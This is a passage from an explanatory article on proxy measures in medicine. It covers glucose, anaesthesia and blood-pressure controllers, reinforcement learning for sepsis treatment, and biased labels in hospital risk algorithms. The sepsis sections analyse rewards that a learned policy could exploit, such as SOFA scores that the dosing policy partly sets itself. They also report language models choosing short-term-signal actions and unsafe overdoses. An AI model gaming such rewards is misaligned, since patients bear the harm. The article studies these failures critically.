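| Leuven (2001) | 1,548 | 80–110 | 180–200 | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| NICE-SUGAR (2009) | 6,104 | 81–108 | 180 or less | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| TGC-fast (2023) | 9,230 | 80–110 | insulin only above 215 | 10.5% | 10.1% |

The Leuven figures cover deaths in intensive care, and the other two cover deaths within 90 days.

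In NICE-SUGAR, staff adjusted insulin using a computer algorithm on the trial's website. Tight control lowered average glucose to 115 mg/dL, compared with 144 in the comparison group, but the odds of death were 14% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). Severe hypoglycaemia, a reading of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8% of the tight group and 0.5% of the other. Low glucose can injure the brain or disturb the heart, so hypoglycaemia is the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, although the sickest patients are also more prone to it.

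TGC-fast tested whether tight glucose control would help patients if a better controller guided it. Its software, LOGIC-Insulin, told nurses how much insulin to give and when to measure glucose again. Median morning glucose was 107 mg/dL with tight control and 140 without, a gap at least as wide as in NICE-SUGAR, but severe hypoglycaemia affected only 1.0% of patients with tight control and 0.7% without. The trial found neither the excess deaths seen in NICE-SUGAR nor any sign of a benefit. Patients left intensive care no sooner, and the difference in deaths was within the range of chance.

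The Leuven patients had received a lot of intravenous glucose soon after admission, which was then a common way to feed the critically ill. TGC-fast withheld intravenous feeding for the first week. Insulin may have helped in 2001 partly by counteracting the effects of this feeding. If so, lowering glucose would have done more for those patients than for later ones.

### Automated insulin delivery in diabetes

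People with type 1 diabetes also use insulin controllers, and for them there is much better evidence supporting time in range as a proxy. Time in range here usually means the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm predicts future levels and adjusts a wearable insulin pump. The user still enters meals.

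In a six-month American trial published in 2019, 112 people used such a system and 56 used a sensor and a pump without the automation. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second. The automated group also spent slightly less time in hypoglycaemia (below 70 mg/dL).

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) gives reason to expect a health benefit. It randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment. Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, from about 9% to about 7%. After an average of six and a half years, it had reduced the risk of diabetic eye disease by 76% among people who had none at the start. Severe hypoglycaemia became about three times as common, but the benefits to eyes, kidneys and nerves were large.

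DCCT participants did not have continuous sensors, so in 2019 Roy Beck and colleagues estimated time in range from the fingerprick readings they had taken seven times in a day, every three months. Each 10 percentage points less time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. If that relationship were wholly causal, the 11-point advantage of the automated system in the 2019 trial would reduce the rate by about 42%. But it is a correlation among patients, and no trial of automated insulin delivery has run long enough to measure the effect on eye disease. The randomised evidence concerns HbA1c, which tracks average glucose closely enough to make a causal inference about time in range reasonable.

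It would be less reasonable to assume that lowering HbA1c helps older people with type 2 diabetes. The ACCORD trial gave 10,251 of them, all at high risk of heart disease, an HbA1c target of either below 6% or 7–7.9%. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years because 257 people had died in the group with the lower target, compared with 203 in the other. These patients were older, took different drugs and aimed for a lower value than the patients for whom HbA1c had been a good guide to outcomes.

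### Depth of anaesthesia

Too little anaesthetic can leave a patient aware during surgery, and too much lowers blood pressure and may harm the brain. Anaesthetists often judge the depth of anaesthesia with the bispectral index (BIS), which a monitor calculates from electrical activity at the forehead. The index runs from 0 to about 100, and the usual range for general anaesthesia is 40–60. A closed-loop system compares the index with a setpoint and adjusts a pump that delivers the anaesthetic propofol.

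Closed-loop anaesthesia systems control the bispectral index (BIS) well. In a multicentre trial of 164 patients by Ngai Liu and colleagues (2006), BIS stayed between 40 and 60 for 89% of the time under automated control and 70% under manual control. Trials of these systems have been too small to detect an effect on survival, so the best evidence comes from trials that compare BIS targets. In the Balanced Anaesthesia trial (2019), anaesthetists aimed for a BIS of 50 or 35 in 6,644 patients aged 60 or over, and achieved medians of 47 and 39. One year later, 6.5% of the lightly anaesthetised patients and 7.2% of the deeply anaesthetised patients had died (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.07).

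Results conflict on whether lighter anaesthesia reduces delirium, a state of confusion, after surgery. In a 515-patient substudy of the same trial, 19% of patients had delirium after light anaesthesia and 28% after deep. In ENGAGES (2019), a trial with 1,232 patients, guidance intended to avoid excessively deep anaesthesia made no significant difference (26% with guidance, 23% without).

BIS can also be low in a patient who is awake, and this error matters more for an automatic pump than for a watchful anaesthetist. In 2015, Peter Schuller and colleagues gave muscle relaxants, but no anaesthetic, to ten awake volunteers. The index fell, in some of them below 50, because it depends partly on electrical activity in the facial muscles. A controller that relied on BIS alone would classify such a patient as adequately anaesthetised and supply no more propofol, though the patient would be awake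 and unable to move or speak.

### Why better readings have brought so little benefit

In the equation $\beta=\gamma\alpha+\delta$, a controller's effect on the patient can be close to zero because the proxy barely affects the outcome (small $\gamma$), because the controller barely changes the proxy (small $\alpha$), or because harm from the treatment cancels the benefit (negative $\delta$). A trial with too few patients can also miss a real effect.

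Small sample size is a good explanation for why FiO2-C did not show a benefit, because its confidence interval is wide and trials of saturation targets had already shown that a lasting difference of about six percentage points can affect survival. It is also a fair explanation for the HPI trial, whose interval includes both a near halving of kidney injury and an increase of half. It does not explain the result of IMPROVE-multi, whose planners had hoped to reduce the primary outcome by about a third, because the confidence interval rules out a relative reduction of more than 7%. It does not explain the result of TGC-fast either, which was larger still and estimated its main outcome, the time to leaving intensive care, very precisely.

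Da Hora Passos and colleagues suggest that low blood pressure may mainly be a sign of a frail patient or a difficult operation. They also cite an experiment in which lowering blood pressure increased oxygen in the inner part of the kidney, probably because the kidney filtered less blood and so had less work. If pressure and kidney oxygen can move in opposite directions, a controller that raises pressure may not be helping the kidney.

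Blood pressure, oxygen and glucose must still matter, because a patient without any one of them dies. The more plausible explanation is that survival changes sharply with each measurement at the extremes but very little within the range that competent staff already maintain. Median exposure to low pressure in the usual-care group of IMPROVE-multi was 48 mmHg-minutes, equivalent to less than ten minutes at 60 mmHg. Removing most of such a small exposure may not matter much. On this view, the same controllers could do more good in a hospital with too few nurses to keep patients out of the extremes, but the large trials mostly took place in well-staffed units.

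Harm from the treatment is clearest for insulin. NICE-SUGAR found more deaths along with a great deal of hypoglycaemia, and TGC-fast found neither. The two trials also fed patients differently, so the comparison does not prove that hypoglycaemia caused the deaths. The evidence is weaker for blood pressure drugs. In IMPROVE-multi, 94.5% of patients with individual targets received noradrenaline, compared with 87.3% of the others. Ten patients with individual targets had heart attacks within 90 days, compared with three of the others, but thirteen heart attacks are too few to support a conclusion. Studies of hospital records link higher doses to kidney injury, but anaesthetists give more of these drugs to sicker patients.

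The proxy is more likely to track patient outcomes in type 1 diabetes than in the other cases. High glucose damages small blood vessels over years, so even a moderate improvement has time to add up, and DCCT compared HbA1c levels in a range where the risk rises steeply. An operation lasts a few hours and most patients leave intensive care within days, so a controller in either setting has little time to prevent gradual damage, but a single episode of severe hypoglycaemia can do harm within minutes.

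## Can a treatment policy be learned from hospital records by rewarding better severity scores?

The controllers in those trials worked towards values that doctors had chosen. A more ambitious approach is to have a computer learn from past patients' records which treatment to give and when. Researchers have tried this mostly for sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs as it reacts to an infection. Sepsis accounts for more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States.

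In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure falls so low that organs get too little blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Either treatment can do harm. For example, a large volume of fluid may restore blood pressure within the hour but later build up in the lungs. Doctors differ in how much of each treatment they give and how soon, so the records show what happened to similar patients who were treated differently.

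### Sepsis as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward. For sepsis, most researchers still follow the set-up of the AI Clinician, a system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a version with these parts:

- Time runs in steps, usually of four hours, over a period of up to 80 hours around the onset of sepsis.
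- The state is a summary of the patient's condition, which a neural network builds from 38 measurements per step and from what happened earlier.
- The action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.
- The reward is 100 points if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

The computer estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the total reward to expect if every later choice is a good one. It repeatedly adjusts its estimates towards

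$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward during the step, $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 here) gives slightly less weight to later rewards. In this way the points for survival work their way back to earlier decisions. The policy then recommends the action with the highest value. The computer learns "offline", meaning that it cannot try a dose and see what happens. If it overestimates a dose that doctors never gave to such patients, nothing in the records will correct the error, so Sun and Tang bar actions that doctors rarely took.

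Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were better on average than the doctors'. Later researchers have tried many other algorithms, but ten of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list still use only four-hour time steps.

If the reward depends only on survival, the computer receives a single number after as many as 20 decisions and has to work out which of them mattered. Many researchers have therefore added intermediate rewards for proxies that respond within hours. For example, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) bases rewards on changes in an index of the patient's risk of death, to represent a clinician's short-term goal of improving the patient's condition.

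### A reward for getting worse and recovering slowly

Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues published a well-known reward of this kind in 2017. It uses lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and the SOFA score, which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. A higher SOFA total, up to 24, means a sicker patient. For each four-hour step, the reward is

$$r=-0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}-2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}),$$

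with a further deduction of 0.025 if the SOFA score stays at the same value above zero. At the end, the computer adds 15 points for survival or subtracts 15 for death. The function tanh squeezes any change into the range from −1 to 1, so that one extreme laboratory value cannot swamp everything else.

The squeezing causes a problem. Suppose that a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four:

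| Step | Lactate | Lactate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 6 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 6 → 5 | +1.52 |
| 3 | 5 → 4 | +1.52 |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | +1.52 |
| 5 | 3 → 2 | +1.52 |
| Total | 2 → 2 | +4.09 |

After 20 hours, most of them with raised lactate, the patient is back at the starting point and the lactate term has added 4.1 points to the reward. It would have added nothing for a patient whose lactate stayed at 2. The penalty for a rise in SOFA score is 0.125 per point, so 4.1 points would offset a rise of 32 points, more than the scale's maximum of 24. Four such cycles fit into an 80-hour record and add 16.4 points, more than the penalty for death.

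A policy is unlikely to learn to push lactate up and down for reward, since it controls only fluid and vasopressors and few records would contain examples of this. The more realistic danger is that the reward favours slow recovery. A treatment that lowers lactate by 4 in a single step earns 2.0 points, while one that lowers it by 1 in each of four steps earns 6.1. The SOFA term avoids this problem because it has no tanh, so a rise and an equal fall cancel out, apart from the discount.

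Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had described a remedy, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer first gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and then pays for each step

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

When the computer adds up these payments over a stay of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all that remains is

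$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero once the stay has ended, by discharge or by death, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. That amount is fixed before the first treatment decision, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policy is best for survival. With $\Phi$ equal to minus the lactate level and no discounting, the rewards for the round trip in the table are −4 and then +1 four times, which sum to zero. A designer who worries about extreme values can still use tanh, provided it is applied to the lactate level inside $\Phi$ and not to the change between steps.

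Shaping of this kind gives the computer earlier feedback without changing what it is ultimately rewarded for. This is appropriate if lactate matters only as a sign of who will survive. Shaping cannot correct a main reward that omits something, such as disability among survivors. It is also guaranteed only to leave the best possible policy unchanged, so with few records a misleading potential may still lead the computer to a worse one.

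### A score that includes the treatment

Removing the tanh would not make SOFA a safe reward, because the score depends partly on the treatment given. In the original scoring table, a patient on no vasopressor gets 0 or 1 cardiovascular points, depending on blood pressure. Any dose of noradrenaline (norepinephrine), the usual first vasopressor, raises that to 3, and a dose above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute raises it to 4.

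Scoring patients as sicker when they receive more of the drug works well for describing them, because those who need more usually are sicker. But a policy that chooses the dose also sets part of its own score. Starting noradrenaline in a patient with one cardiovascular point immediately adds at least two points, whatever happens to the organs, and stopping it too early removes them. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, as when paracetamol lowers a temperature without treating the infection.

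The original table also omits vasopressin, a hormone doctors use as a second vasopressor. If adding vasopressin lowers the noradrenaline dose from 0.12 to 0.09, the SOFA score improves by a point even if blood pressure and organ function don't change.

### OVISS and the case for early vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a model to decide when a patient already on noradrenaline should also get vasopressin. Each hour, the model could start vasopressin or wait. The study, called OVISS, used the records of 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The model learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the main tests used 10,217 patients at other hospitals.

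The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive care research, lists the rewards:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to 65 mmHg or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Noradrenaline dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
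| Patient dies | −20 |

The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower noradrenaline dose (0.20 instead of 0.37). When a doctor's decision matched the model's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

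The reward arguably favours vasopressin by construction, because earlier randomised trials had shown that vasopressin reduces the need for noradrenaline, and the model earns a point when the noradrenaline dose falls. It may earn far more through the SOFA score. The computer awards points every hour for changes over the following hours, so it counts the same improvement repeatedly. Read literally, the rules give 18 points for a single lasting drop in SOFA (3 in each of six successive hours) and 4 points for a single lasting cut in noradrenaline. If Kalimouttou and colleagues scored SOFA in the original way, using vasopressin to lower the noradrenaline dose from 0.12 to 0.09 earns both, and the total of 22 points outweighs the penalty for a death.

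The Bottom Line's reviewer noticed the double counting and also found that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours collects 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies after 44 hours (44 points for the hours survived, minus 20 for death). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note more generally that small, repeated rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death, and suggest repeating the analysis with a reward that prevents this. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead gave every component the same weight, which made death count for even less, and the results were no longer statistically significant.

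The odds ratio of 0.81 compares deaths, not reward points, which is the best reply to the objection. A lopsided reward may explain why the model recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone, but it cannot by itself make the patients who got that treatment live longer. The case for OVISS therefore depends on whether something other than vasopressin could explain the difference in deaths.

### Could better care explain the result?

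Doctors who start vasopressin promptly may also be quicker to give antibiotics or drain an abscess. The data did not include the source of the infection or how long doctors took to deal with it. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention, and they made several checks.

One was the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, it is

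$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

When the outcome is common, statisticians approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, here $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$. Its reciprocal, $R=1.11$, gives $E=1.46$, the value the study reports. A hidden factor that made both death and departure from the rule 1.46 times as likely could account for the whole difference. The same formula applied to the upper end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27, so a hidden factor of that strength would be enough to make the result inconclusive. Prompt antibiotics and an attentive team could plausibly have effects of that size.

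Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked for associations that should not exist. They found none between following the rule and whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. This result is reassuring about programming errors, but it is little help in judging whether the rule improves care, since better care would presumably prevent deaths in odd and even hours alike.

Another test replaced the model's rule with a crude one that started vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. If prompt doctors simply gave better care overall, this rule should have looked beneficial too, but it did not (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). The result also raises doubts about the model, because its policy is fairly similar to the crude one. It recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, at a median of four hours. Any benefit must therefore come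 from choosing the right hour for each patient, and when the model recommended vasopressin and the doctors gave it, the hours matched in only 14% of cases.

Three other simple rules did worse than the doctors' actual practice. Murray and colleagues consider these rules weak comparisons for the model because they start vasopressin so late, for example only when noradrenaline exceeds 0.7. They propose a rule that starts it at 0.25, in line with current guidelines. If that rule did as well as the model, hospitals would not need the model.

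The result also depends on technical choices. It was not significant with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, and with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, Murray and colleagues report a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The approximate risk ratio of 0.90 from OVISS lies within that interval, so the trials do not contradict it, but they did not test the model's timing. OVISS gives a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not yet to give the drug to 87% of patients.

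### Judging a policy that nobody has used

Researchers can judge a new policy before any trial through off-policy evaluation. This method uses records of patients treated at their doctors' discretion to estimate how the policy would have performed. The result is a second proxy, because the reward being estimated is already a stand-in for patients' health. In OVISS, for example, one such estimate put the model's reward 31 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52).

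The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would. For patient $i$, the weight is a product over all the decisions in the stay:

$$w_i=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

Each factor is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that doctors would. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards $G_i$:

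$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights can become extremely uneven. Sun and Tang let the new policy take its preferred action 90% of the time and imitate the doctors the other 10%. If doctors choose the preferred action half the time, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1.9 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1, a 19-fold difference. If the decisions were also independent, doctors would match the policy at all 20 steps in only about one stay in a million. Sun and Tang cap the weights to limit this unevenness.

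The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 10 patients out of 1,000 have a weight of 100 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is 12.

Sun and Tang had 18,377 intensive care stays and set aside about 2,760 of them for the final test. For one of their best policies, which made decisions every two hours, the effective sample size was 81. Its estimated survival rate was 95.2% (95% confidence interval 92.6 to 97.1), compared with 94.1% under the doctors. At the death rate in this data, about five of 81 patients would die, and the policy's apparent advantage amounts to less than one death.

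Choosing among many policies makes the problem worse. In Sun and Tang's experiments, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was smallest, and fell as it grew. A researcher who picked the policy with the highest estimate would mostly be picking one whose estimate was high by luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, though they had to set the cut-offs by hand.

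The method also learns least from the cases where a new policy would matter most. The Bottom Line's reviewer points out that weighting by agreement favours clear-cut cases, in which the model and the doctors do the same thing, over difficult cases, in which they differ.

Whether a change appears to help can depend on the estimator. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to choose sepsis treatments, with and without a simulator that predicted the patient's response. With the simulator, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 9.1 to 10.0 by weighted importance sampling but fell from 8.2 to 4.1 by a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines the weights with predictions of future reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that untrained language models may misread the simulator and choose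 actions that improve short-term signals but worsen later outcomes.

All three language models that Wu and colleagues tested scored higher than doctors on both estimates, even without the simulator. Yet the researchers classed 1.6% to 2.6% of the models' choices as unsafe overdosing, compared with 0.2% of the doctors'. It seems far more likely that the estimates are missing something than that the doctors are much too cautious.

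### Cause and effect in four-hour steps

Dividing a record into steps can also scramble the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at 8:00, a doctor starts noradrenaline at 8:15, and the pressure is normal from 9:00 until noon. Averaging everything from 8:00 to noon produces a record of a patient with nearly normal pressure who receives noradrenaline. The average already includes the effect of the drug, so the model learns from information the doctor did not have at 8:15.

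*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) cites work on sepsis showing that this look-ahead bias is a significant risk (Shengpu Tang and colleagues, *Off by a beat*, 2026). The recommended remedy is to pair each action with the readings from the step before, but that creates the opposite error. The low pressure at 8:00 prompted the drug, but because both belong to the same step, the computer now treats the low pressure as a result of the drug.

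Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high or low glucose readings that led to a matching change in insulin. Clinicians typically responded within about 15 minutes, so the reading and the response usually fell into the same step. Even with one-hour steps, the remedy reversed the order of cause and effect in over 70% of these pairs, and the share rose with longer steps.

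The researchers then measured how much averaging the data harmed the learned policies, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients and irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours between decisions. They trained the same algorithms on the original timings and on averaged data, then tested each policy on virtual patients it had not seen in training. Policies trained on the original timings did better than the policy that had produced the data. Every policy trained on four-hour averages did worse than the data-producing policy, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings.

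Standard evaluation did not detect this failure. When the researchers estimated the policies' performance from the same averaged data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the baseline, but the policies' actual performance only equalled the baseline or fell below it. Evaluation on the original timings was reasonably accurate. The simulated dataset contained 10 million steps, so a lack of data does not explain the failure. The size of the effect may be different in sepsis, because the simulated intervals were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Still, 43 of the 50 hospital-record studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data into regular steps.

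Shorter time steps preserve more of the timing but add decisions at which the policy and the doctors can disagree. In Sun and Tang's tests, the effective sample size for their more stable policies was over 300 with eight-hour data and at most 50 with one-hour data. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times and using an algorithm that allows for irregular intervals. This avoids the averaging but does not address the shortage of patients whose doctors agreed with the policy.

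### Learning the reward itself

Some researchers now have the computer learn the reward too. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, start from discharge summaries, the accounts that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model reads each summary and grades the stay from 1, a death after rapid and perhaps preventable deterioration, to 5, a good recovery. A second model then learns a reward for each step, such that the steps of a better stay add up to more. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two patients, the modelled probability that stay $i$ is the better one is

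$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

For instance, a 2-point lead gives a probability of 88%. Training gives more weight to pairs with very different grades and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

A reward based on severity scores can distinguish a survivor who recovers well from one who leaves hospital with failing kidneys, which a reward for survival cannot. Tan and colleagues report that policies learned with this reward were associated with more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock. Mortality was about the same as with policies learned from outcome-based rewards. These results come from existing records, so they share the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

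Grades based on discharge summaries may be biased, because the doctor who writes the summary already knows whether the patient lived and may describe the same treatment more favorably if so. Each stay also gets only one grade, so the algorithm still has to estimate which doses contributed to it. Discharge summaries are probably a better proxy for health than a change in lactate, but they depend on how doctors write.

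Other researchers infer the reward from what doctors do. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts treatment decisions into better and worse ones and learns a reward that reproduces the ranking. Its estimated mortality was 19.6% lower than that of the best competing method. However, it identifies clearly bad decisions by their immediate adverse effects, so it still relies on the short-term readings that a learned reward was supposed to replace. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combines the main factors behind deaths with indicators from treatment guidelines.

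*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for comparing algorithms, still bases its reward on a smoothed version of the SOFA score, with a penalty for vasopressors. It leaves lactate out of the reward and tracks it separately as a safety measure, which is sensible because a policy has less opportunity to exploit a measurement that does not affect its reward.

### Trials with patients

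Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had tested a learned policy prospectively in people. One concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes, one brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and one incontinence after prostate surgery. None concerned sepsis, so the review contains no randomised trial of a learned sepsis policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside.

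Such a trial would have to be large. If 40% of patients with septic shock die, and following the rule lowers that to 36%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

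## What happens when a clinical model is trained on a convenient label?

Many hospital models predict something about a patient and leave the treatment to staff. Engineers usually train these models on a label already in the records, such as a bill, a diagnosis code or a prescription. If the label differs systematically from patients' needs, a model can predict it almost perfectly and still direct care to the wrong people.

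Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but group B gets 20% less care for the same illness because its clinics are further away. A hospital predicts each patient's cost exactly and gives extra help to those above $10,000. A patient in group B who reaches that cost has an illness that would have cost $12,500 in group A, so members of group B have to be 25% sicker to qualify. Better cost data would not close the gap, because the predictions are already exact. Random billing errors would do much less damage, since they mostly average out over many records.

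### Health cost as a label for health need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues reported such a gap in commercial software that affected millions of Americans. Health systems used the software to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex illnesses. It calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but did not use race. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors helped decide whether those between the 55th and the 96th did.

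The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the software predicted it about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked only the label would have passed the software. According to the study's figures, reproduced in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost an average of 35,541 dollars and white patients 34,059.

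Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more kidney failure than white patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

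The researchers simulated a fairer ranking to estimate the effect on enrolment. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This increase is much smaller than in the simulation, because the simulation used patients' actual health and a model has to predict it. The top 3% chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model, so a hospital that switched would predict costs somewhat less accurately.

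The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve that concern for this product. A more serious limitation is that a count of chronic conditions is also a convenient label. It misses undiagnosed illness, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses depend on clinicians' judgement and on access to care. If Black patients' illnesses go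 undiagnosed more often, the true gap was larger than the one in the study. Even a perfect measure of need would be a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme.

### What has changed since 2019

Cost was the usual label in 2019. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in September 2026, argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label because it is reliable, well measured and related to illness.

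Researchers now have better ways to compare labels before they build a system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups of patients. Among high-risk patients, the measure showed a clear difference between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but no significant difference when the label was active chronic conditions.

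Adding inputs can also make a model worse when its label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recommends leaving out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. For example, patients who live far from a clinic may be slightly sicker than average but cost less. Including distance would then improve the model's predictions of cost but worsen its ranking of patients by need.

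There is less evidence that hospitals' everyday tools have changed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and found that all four predict use of care rather than need for it. A patient who is too ill or too poor to come back therefore counts as a good result.

### Labels made from clinicians' actions

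Other labels record what doctors did. Hospitals cannot measure sepsis directly, so engineers may label a patient as having it if the bill includes a sepsis code or someone started antibiotics. Both depend on a doctor having suspected sepsis. The doctor's earlier actions, such as ordering a blood culture, are among the best predictors of such a label, so a model that relies on them sends an alert after the doctor already suspects sepsis.

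Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an author of an outside evaluation says Epic's definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, is imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

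Evaluators usually judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the 2021 evaluation found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83.

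Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested how much the model added to what doctors already knew. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. Doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases. The researchers scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its late predictions:

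| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients, so an alert at that stage did not help identify who had sepsis.

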